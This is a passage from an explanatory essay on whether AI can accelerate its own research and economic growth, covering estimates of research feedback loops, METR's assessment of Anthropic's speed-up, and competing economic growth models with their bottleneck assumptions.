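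Funding could limit progress sooner. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in that quarter but made an operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can meet those commitments if revenue keeps multiplying, but if revenue only grows quickly, it will have to renegotiate them or find investors to cover the difference.

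Research problems also get harder, because once the easy gains are made, each further improvement takes more work than the last. Tadepalli's examples of gains that can't be repeated are removing duplicates from the training text and discovering that models had been too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Companies have kept up by hiring. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, but a company of 5,000 people growing at that rate would have more than 300,000 after five years.

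None of these limits would stop progress. If training compute stopped growing and methods kept improving as before, the 46 percent estimate implies that METR's time horizon would double about every nine months instead of every four. In practice the slowdown would be worse, because researchers would also have too few chips for experiments. The shortage of researchers differs from the other limits because AI itself might relieve it.

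### The feedback loop

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. The mathematician Irving J. Good predicted in 1966 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Opinions still differ on how close this is. According to *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop by Newman, Khan and colleagues, some observers take the growing use of AI in AI companies' research as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

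Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on r, the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Efficiency here means the amount of research labor that AI supplies from a fixed set of chips.

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. AI then does research twice as fast. If r is 2, the next doubling requires about 1.41 times as much research as the first, so it takes 1.41 / 2 times as long, or about 8.5 months. If r is 0.5, the next doubling requires four times as much research, so it takes 4 / 2 times as long, or 24 months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before.

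| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 192 months | 31 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 17 months | 24 months | 7.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 11.5 months | 11 months | 10 months | 4.6 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 months | 2.8 years |

With r at 2, the mathematics allows infinitely many doublings within three and a half years, though in practice some other limit would take over first. With r below one, the loop fades, and progress falls back to the pace that new chips and new staff can support. The table also shows that progress can look almost the same for years whether r is above or below one, so someone watching the first few doublings would struggle to tell an r of 1.07 from an r of 1.

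Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli measures both in log points (the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor) and gets 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. He lists other published estimates: 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Most are above one, but nearly all have ranges that extend below one.

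The value of r depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used. Dividing the sixfold estimate by the same growth in staff would give an r of about 2.1, and the threefold estimate would give about 1.3. Both estimates are for progress in training models, however. The number of AI researchers a company can run on its chips depends on the computing power needed to run a finished model, and Tadepalli's main source for that is a small set of open models over a short period.

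### Experiments need chips too

The table leaves out the experiments that research requires. A thousand AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and their tests would compete for the same chips.

A simple way to include this is to assume that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so that research input is the square root of their product. If the chips for experiments are fixed, doubling AI labor raises research input by only 41 percent. Under this assumption, even an r of 2 gives no acceleration, because every doubling takes 12 months. With an r of 1.07, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last.

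The square-root formula may overstate how much extra researchers speed up progress, because it assumes that more labor can always make up for missing experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is below one, the scarcer input eventually limits progress. If it is zero, research needs labor and compute in fixed proportions, and extra AI researchers achieve nothing once all the chips are in use. Existing estimates for AI research, according to Tadepalli, range from zero to values at which labor and compute easily replace each other, which leaves the true value largely unknown.

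AI can also ease the limit on experimental compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so better programming could not explain a better result. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and compared Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute. AI models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

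A gain of 2.3 times in experimental efficiency would be like giving a company short of chips 2.3 times as many for its experiments. But eight tasks is a small sample, and tasks have to be compact to fit into a test. METR's November tests examined a different kind of judgment and had a less encouraging result, as its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The difference may be that choosing the next experiment on a given problem is easier to learn than choosing the problem.

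### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Using the number r to describe AI research assumes that it is all one kind of work, so that enough mediocre researchers could match a brilliant one. Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, thinks this is implausible. His paper, published in October 2026, therefore splits AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each chip on those tasks.

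An explosion in his model requires both. If AI became almost free to run but could do only half the tasks, people would move to the other half, and their speed would still limit research. Unlimited AI labor can multiply human research output by at most (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where a is the share of tasks AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, the limit is about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold if it can do 90 percent.

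Suppose that AI could do every task but never became cheaper to run. The chips would supply a fixed amount of labor, spread over more kinds of work. If that labor equaled that of the human staff, research output could at most double, and then progress would slow again as the problems got harder.

Each part has its own version of r, and both have to exceed one. For efficiency, r is the 1.07 already mentioned. For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has grown at 1.93 log points a year since 2023, and counts only the 46 percent of that growth that came from better methods. Using the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. This gives an r of about 3.5.

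All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from their plausible ranges:

- Both conditions held in 49 percent of draws, which means an explosion.
- Only the capability condition held in 37 percent.
- Only the efficiency condition held in 7 percent, and neither held in another 7 percent.

He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. His breakdown of the uncertainty is more useful. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of it, more than knowing everything else in the model would. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. Frontier developers have the data to estimate this rate more precisely, but they mostly don't share it.

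Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out training compute and experiment compute. Including limits on experiments would make an explosion harder to reach. His capability figure of 3.5 also relies on METR's clean, self-contained tasks. If AI's time horizon grows more slowly on messy research than on those tasks, as Naam suspects it does on everyday work, the figure is too high, but it would have to fall a long way before it became the binding condition.

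### Loops through the whole economy

AI research is only one of the feedback loops. AI that works in factories and offices raises output, some of that output pays for more chips, and more chips run more AI. AI can also help design better chips. Davidson and colleagues combine these loops in one model and ask how much work AI would have to take over before the loops sustained themselves.

In one model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that it keeps accelerating, whatever its rate, if AI automates just 13 percent of tasks in every sector, including research. Automating 8 percent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to research have historically diminished more slowly in hardware than in other sectors.

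The 13 percent figure rests on an explicit assumption that no task is a bottleneck. The calculation combines tasks using a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which the elasticity of substitution is exactly one. If AI does 13 percent of tasks and the supply of AI labor grows 100-fold, output rises by about 80 percent. Each further 100-fold increase raises output by about 80 percent again, without limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, output could never rise more than 15 percent, however much AI labor there was, because the other 87 percent of the work would limit it.

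The 13 percent threshold assumes a world without bottlenecks, but the paper treats bottlenecks as an important feature of the real world. It argues that AI could keep automating new tasks fast enough to overcome the slowdown they cause. That may be right, but the outcome would then depend on the speed of automation, and reaching 13 percent would not be enough by itself.

If the loops are only just strong enough to cross the threshold, runaway growth could take many decades. But in one rough calculation, which again ignores bottlenecks, Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research and a little automation elsewhere. Their model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years.

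### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These models project what would happen if AI did enough of the research. The best public evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing employee surveys and the company's data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

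The public evidence for faster progress at Anthropic comes from the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that unreleased models matter because a single jump, at Mythos, could still explain the speed-up in public models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since disclosed scores for three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2.

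Faster progress does not prove that AI caused it. Progress on Epoch's index had already sped up once in 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged, and people developed those models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the new acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

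The size of the speed-up is much less certain than the headline. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, and the strongest models are nearing the maximum scores.

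Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because Anthropic used its right to redact confidential material. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. The 80 percent figure is therefore largely METR's judgment, though the 1.9 figure is public evidence. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic while the two organizations were in talks.

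Even so, the result changed the views of people who had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that report had a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

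Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to that progress. On November 10, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

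If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

1. Effective compute grows through both more training compute and better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
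2. Better methods come from both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips for experiments grow no faster, labor has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes more labor every month. Cotra's guess for the present is about 10 times.

A tenfold speed-up of this kind is as if every researcher had ten working days for each calendar day, which is far better than having ten times as many colleagues. It roughly matches Anthropic employees' informal reports of a 12-fold gain. Cotra writes that if the gain compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

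The arithmetic is sound, but it magnifies any error in the starting estimate. If progress has sped up by 1.4 times instead of 2, the same steps give a labor gain of roughly 2.5 to 3. The employees' reports are weak grounds for choosing between these estimates. In a randomized trial, METR (2025) found that experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, but thought the tools had made them faster. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it judged a staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse.

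Repeating the trial with better tools has become difficult because developers no longer want to work without them. In METR's February 2026 update, one participant said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much the old way. Such developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most, so the trial understates the gain from AI.

### Measuring AI's share of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Tadepalli describes what appears to be the same estimate, for which Anthropic divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how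 far AI had automated it.

Anthropic used Claude models to rate Claude's own contribution. It has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check whether AI leads the hard tasks or the routine ones. The rise from under 1 percent is more informative than the level, if the models applied the same standard in both months. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the rise that Claude will lead most of the research by the middle of 2027, but half a year of data is weak support for that forecast.

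How much AI speeds up research also depends on more than its share of the work. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks that people still lead, or smaller, if supervising the AI takes up much of the time it saves.

Lines of code are an even worse measure of research speed. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) reports from a securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, but nobody thinks Anthropic's research is going 45 times as fast.

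AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same function. People also use it to write programs that nobody would have bothered with before, such as an extra chart or a tool needed for a single afternoon. A large part of a company's code goes into customer products and doesn't help build the next model. Researchers also spend much of their time on things other than coding, including deciding what to test, waiting for results and working out what the results mean. If coding took half of a researcher's time in 2024 and AI has made it 45 times faster, the whole job goes just under twice as fast. If AI made coding instantaneous, the job would go exactly twice as fast, no matter how many more lines AI wrote.

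## How automation raises output and what holds it back

The work that AI can't do limits a whole economy just as it limits a single researcher. The gain from automation depends on how cheap machine work becomes and how much work still requires people. The models are easiest to follow if we start with the extreme case, in which people do no work.

### An economy run entirely by machines

Suppose machines do every job, including building more machines. Output then depends only on the amount of capital, so the economy grows as fast as its capital does. Each year people invest the part of output they don't consume, and some of the existing capital wears out:

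growth = savings rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

In a typical rich country, people save about a quarter of output, a dollar of capital yields about 33 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. If full automation left these figures unchanged, output would grow by 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3.3 percent a year. That is barely above the long-run US rate with human workers, so automation would free everyone from work but would hardly speed up growth.

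Extra saving cannot raise growth to 30 percent, because even if people saved all their output, growth would be only 28 percent. If they save a quarter of output, growth of 30 percent requires 0.35 / 0.25 = 1.4 units of output per unit of capital, more than four times the present figure.

Saving matters more at lower growth rates. *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania in which annual growth is either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds to automation.

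An economy can get more output from each unit of capital by changing what that capital consists of. Much of it today is housing, roads and offices, which are useful to people but don't build anything. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own capital. If such an economy concentrated on the industries that matter most for making more machines, it could double in about a year with no new technology beyond the automation itself. This is a maximum rate, for an economy devoted to expanding itself rather than producing what people want to consume.

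### Cheap copies and new ideas

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth could become explosive because AI workers could be cheap and quick to multiply, produce new ideas, and take over a large share of tasks within a few years.

The argument from cheap AI workers does not depend on new ideas. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, investors can buy either ordinary capital or AI workers as productive as the average American. They price an AI worker by estimating that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a amount of computing that cost about $15,000 on 2023 hardware. They calculate that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the savings rate. If people save 20 percent of output, this limit is almost exactly the estimated $15,000. Each dollar of capital would then yield about $1.50 a year, because most of the capital would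 be very cheap labor.

The result is sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produce. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect hardware prices to keep halving about every two and a half years, which would make an AI worker 16 times cheaper after a decade. Chips are likely to depreciate fast, which would also raise the required savings rate. If 30 percent of capital wears out each year, the savings rate has to be about 40 percent, a level that some East Asian countries have reached.

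The formula also assumes that AI workers need very little equipment. Growth is fastest when 70 percent of investment goes into AI workers, which leaves only about $6,400 of other capital for each $15,000 worker. The United States now has about $420,000 of capital per worker, including buildings. An AI that drafts contracts might manage with $6,400 of equipment, but one that builds houses needs a body, tools and materials. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the cost of robots.

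It is also unclear what all these AI workers would produce. When a population doubles, output can double because there are twice as many customers for the same goods. If only the AI workforce grows, each person would have to consume more to use the extra output. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this makes explosive growth harder if AI doesn't speed up research, but argue that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would multiply output many times without new technology, if resources allowed it.

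New ideas strengthen the case because any number of factories can use the same idea at once. Doubling all the workers and machines should roughly double output, since people could build a second copy of every workplace. If research input also doubles, technology improves. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research input eventually multiplies total factor productivity by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25 percent. Doubling everything therefore multiplies output by about 2.5. The extra output pays for more machines and more AI researchers, so growth gets faster with each round.

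Rich economies don't accelerate like this today because people are an essential input, and populations no longer grow in step with income. When they did, a feedback loop between ideas and output made growth speed up until about 1880, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. AI that could replace people in research and production would restart the loop, because investors could spend money to add AI workers.

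In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the loop works even if doubling the workers and machines somewhat less than doubles output, for example because land is limited. The exponent on these inputs has to be above 0.68, where 1 would mean that output exactly doubles. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that research productivity is falling sharply and that the 0.68 result depends on "mammoth assumptions". The estimate that doubling research input raises productivity by 25 percent already reflects past falls in research productivity, so those falls by themselves don't stop the loop. A steeper fall could, because if doubling research input raised productivity by only 7 percent, the exponent would have to be above 0.9, leaving much less room for scarce land or energy.

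Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even". They warn against putting much confidence in that estimate because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. In a debate with Besiroglu, Clancy similarly objects that simplifications that are harmless in a model's usual setting may matter a great deal outside it. Besiroglu answers that growth has sped up on roughly this scale before, with industrialization and probably with the adoption of farming. Those changes took generations or longer, so they are better evidence that growth can accelerate than that it can do so within a decade or two.

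### When some tasks still need people

AI may take over many tasks but not all. Economists study this case by treating output as a combination of tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between them. As in AI research, if the elasticity is below one, the scarce tasks limit output, however plentiful the others become.

Suppose machines make half of all tasks almost free, and the elasticity is 0.5. The people who did those tasks move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many workers, which doubles output. Output doubles again because the automated tasks are no longer scarce, for a fourfold gain. The general limit on the gain is the one Tadepalli uses for research, (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)), where s is now the share of all tasks that become almost free. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is (1/(1 − s))^2, or a hundredfold gain if machines do 90 percent of tasks.

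If the displaced workers find nothing else to do, the gain shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 − s):

| Elasticity | Half of tasks, workers idle | Half of tasks, workers move | 90% of tasks, workers idle | 90% of tasks, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 2-fold | no gain | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 4-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.6 | 2.8-fold | 5.7-fold | 32-fold | about 320-fold |

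These are one-time gains in the level of output, so the growth rate depends on how long they take. A fourfold gain means growth of 9.7 percent a year if it takes 15 years and 4.7 percent if it takes 30. A hundredfold gain means 36 percent a year over 15 years and 17 percent over 30. AI that could do half of all tasks would therefore transform living standards, but growth would probably stay below 10 percent a year unless companies adopted it very quickly.

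The hundredfold case is the basis of Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from rapid automation, which they consider less robust than their other two. Its "almost free" condition is hard to meet. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labor force. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. They also admit that they have no good estimate of how many tasks would remain for people.

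### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories now make far more per worker. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or people would stop becoming musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, and so does other work that is hard to speed up, such as nursing and teaching. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

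Uneven automation holds back growth because people spend a smaller share of their income on whatever becomes cheap. Suppose households spend half their money on goods and half on care, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. If goods become 100 times cheaper relative to care, their share of spending falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. Productivity growth of 20 percent a year in goods then adds less than 2 percentage points to overall growth, down from about 10 at the start.

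Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago. In their account, growth could stay steady as machines took over more tasks, because the remaining tasks became a larger part of the economy. Their models also allow for explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

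### Weak links in the American record

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since tested the argument against US data in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They call tasks "weak links" when the scarcest of them limits total output. A desktop computer, for example, has about 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. But as Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute.

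Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87 percent of later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. By the same reasoning, improving AI at tasks that machines already do would add much less to growth than using AI to automate new ones.

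These numbers depend on ChatGPT's answers. Jones and Tonetti asked it which tasks businesses had automated by each year, a method they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Their calculations of what AI could add don't depend on ChatGPT's answers. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5, making everything software now does infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. In a more ambitious case, they assume cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in all of it would raise GDP by less than 20 percent if nothing else changed. If the displaced workers moved to other tasks, the formula in the previous section would put the gain nearer 80 percent.

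Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, with machines taking over research as well as production:

- If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be without any acceleration.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

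Weak links delay an explosion in this model but don't rule one out. Whether it happens depends on the last few tasks being automated. If 5 percent of tasks always needed people, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent would raise output about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5 percent, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year. In the simulation based on past business experience, paths with and without such a remainder look the same for 75 years, so economic data during that time would do little to show which path the economy was on.

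Their model treats every task as essential, which may be too pessimistic. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, distinguishes bottleneck work, which output needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Live theater, for example, may always need human actors, but an economy can build more power stations without more actors. If most of the tasks that resist automation are supplementary, they could keep people employed without holding back the rest of the economy.

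### How Acemoglu arrives at 0.66 percent

Acemoglu's forecast is much lower than any of these long-run gains because it covers only ten years and a limited set of tasks. It uses a simple principle. If a task accounts for 1 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1 percent more from the same resources. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his inputs:

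1. AI could affect tasks that make up 20 percent of GDP.
2. Within ten years, companies will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those tasks, which leaves 4.6 percent of GDP.
3. On those tasks, AI cuts labor costs by 27 percent on average.
4. Labor makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14 percent.

Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent over the decade.

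The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula. They assume that AI could affect tasks that make up 60 percent of GDP, that half of those tasks are worth automating, that the saving is 40 percent and that labor's share is 57 percent. The result is 6.8 percent, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. The difference comes from multiplying three moderately higher inputs together.

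Acemoglu published his estimate in 2024, and AI has improved a lot since then. The 27 percent saving came from experiments with early chatbots and the 23 percent from a study of computer vision, and both now look too low. But even if companies automated all the affected tasks and the labor cost of those tasks fell to zero, the formula would give 0.20 × 0.535, or 10.7 percent over ten years. That is 16 times the original estimate but still only about 1 percent a year. The figure is rough because the formula is an approximation for small changes. For annual growth to reach double digits, AI would have to take over far more than a fifth of the economy or greatly speed up the invention of new technology, an effect the formula leaves out.

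### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas expect much more from AI than Acemoglu does. They suggest 4 to 5 percent a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and they agree that nothing in growth theory rules out double digits. A slightly extended version of the model they teach undergraduates produces a growth explosion with innocent-looking inputs. Their objection is that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold in reality:

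1. **AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.** Moll and Imas expect "long and variable lags" between what AI can do and what shows up in GDP.
2. **People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.** If they spend the savings on things AI can't produce cheaply, Baumol's cost disease sets in. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational" goods. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, defines the last group as goods and services whose value is partly that a human provided them.
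3. **Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.** Workers who lose their wages buy less. Spending on new machines could fill the gap for a while, but firms invest only if they expect to sell what the machines make.
4. **AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.** Weak links make this danger worse, since an attack on one essential part, such as the payment system, can stop everything that depends on it.
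5. **Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.** This requires the research feedback loop to sustain itself.

The list is most persuasive on timing. If the five conditions were independent and each 70 percent likely, the chance of all five holding would be 17 percent. But they are not independent, because AI good enough to automate research would also be better at messy jobs, and fast growth would encourage firms to invest.

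Some of the five are also probably unnecessary. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, sufficiently cheap AI workers produce growth of 30 percent without any technological progress. Cyberattacks would have to get steadily worse to hold growth down for long, because a constant yearly loss makes an economy smaller but doesn't slow its growth. The argument depends mostly on fast automation and continued spending on what AI automates.

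Moll and Imas think AI insiders expect too much growth mainly because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. In an AI company, almost all the work is done on computers and colleagues adopt new tools immediately, which is not true of a hospital or a building firm.

### The reply from GATE

The most detailed reply is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of how AI investment affects the economy. In the model, investment in chips and research makes AI more capable, which lets it do a larger share of tasks. This raises output, part of which pays for the next round of investment. The model includes bottlenecks between tasks and the cost of expanding quickly. Users can change its assumptions on a public website.

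Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, conclude from simulations that economists overrate Baumol effects. With the default settings, world output can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent once it can do 50 to 70 percent. They then assume that investors are unsure how far automation can go, that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, and that displaced workers never find other work. Even with these obstacles, growth reaches 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive near full automation.

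GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. At that value, making 30 percent of tasks almost free raises output at most about 2.4-fold, even if every displaced worker moves to another task. With growth of 20 percent a year, output would reach that limit in about five years. Output in GATE can keep growing quickly only because AI keeps automating new tasks, so the result depends on the pace of automation as well as on weak bottlenecks.

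That pace is the least believable part. The default run has world output growing 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also has $25 trillion invested in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between modeled and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may instead see obstacles the model omits. GATE leaves out robots and the time companies need to learn a new system, and it counts a task as automated as soon as AI can do it. It therefore addresses Moll and Imas's points about spending and bottlenecks but not about the speed of adoption.

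GATE also leaves out some things that would raise its projected growth, namely productivity growth outside AI and runaway improvement in software alone. Epoch AI says the results depend on the model's assumptions and are more reliable for general patterns than for numbers. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model, finds its assumptions about the cost of rapid expansion controversial but welcomes it as "a starting point to argue about". Erdil started the GATE project and Besiroglu coordinated it, so its results are not independent support for their views.

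### How easily one task makes up for another

The dispute over bottlenecks depends most on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and GATE uses about 0.6. If machines take over 90 percent of tasks and the displaced workers stay idle, output rises 2.7-fold at 0.3 and 32-fold at 0.6. Over 30 years, those increases amount to annual growth of 3.3 percent and 12 percent, respectively.

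Neither side has measured this number directly, so both rely on studies of how readily firms replace workers with capital when wages rise. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 and consider values below about one-third implausibly low. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with an average of 0.3, along with newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7, but they consider all these figures too high for this purpose. When wages rise, a firm can also give machines tasks that people used to do, so capital and labor appear to replace each other more easily than the tasks themselves do. This is a good reason to prefer a value below Erdil and Besiroglu's range. Over decades, though, firms can also redesign their products and methods to need less of whatever is scarce, which raises the number.

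The elasticity matters less as the share of automated tasks approaches 100 percent. Even at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation ends in explosive growth once machines can do every task. In the near term, the pace of adoption may matter more than the elasticity or the share of tasks automated, because even a hundredfold gain produces modest annual growth if it takes a century.

Spending on computers gives some evidence about the elasticity. If it is below one, people spend a smaller share of income on something as it gets cheaper, because they don't buy enough extra to offset the lower price. Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of income in private business rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3 percent as computing power kept multiplying. The current steep rise in AI spending doesn't show that the elasticity is high, because AI is also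 taking over new tasks, which raises its share whatever the elasticity. Spending on tasks that AI already does well is better evidence. If the price of a translated page falls 100-fold and customers order only ten times as many pages, they spend a tenth as much, and further improvements in machine translation add very little to GDP.

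## Robots and the expansion of physical production

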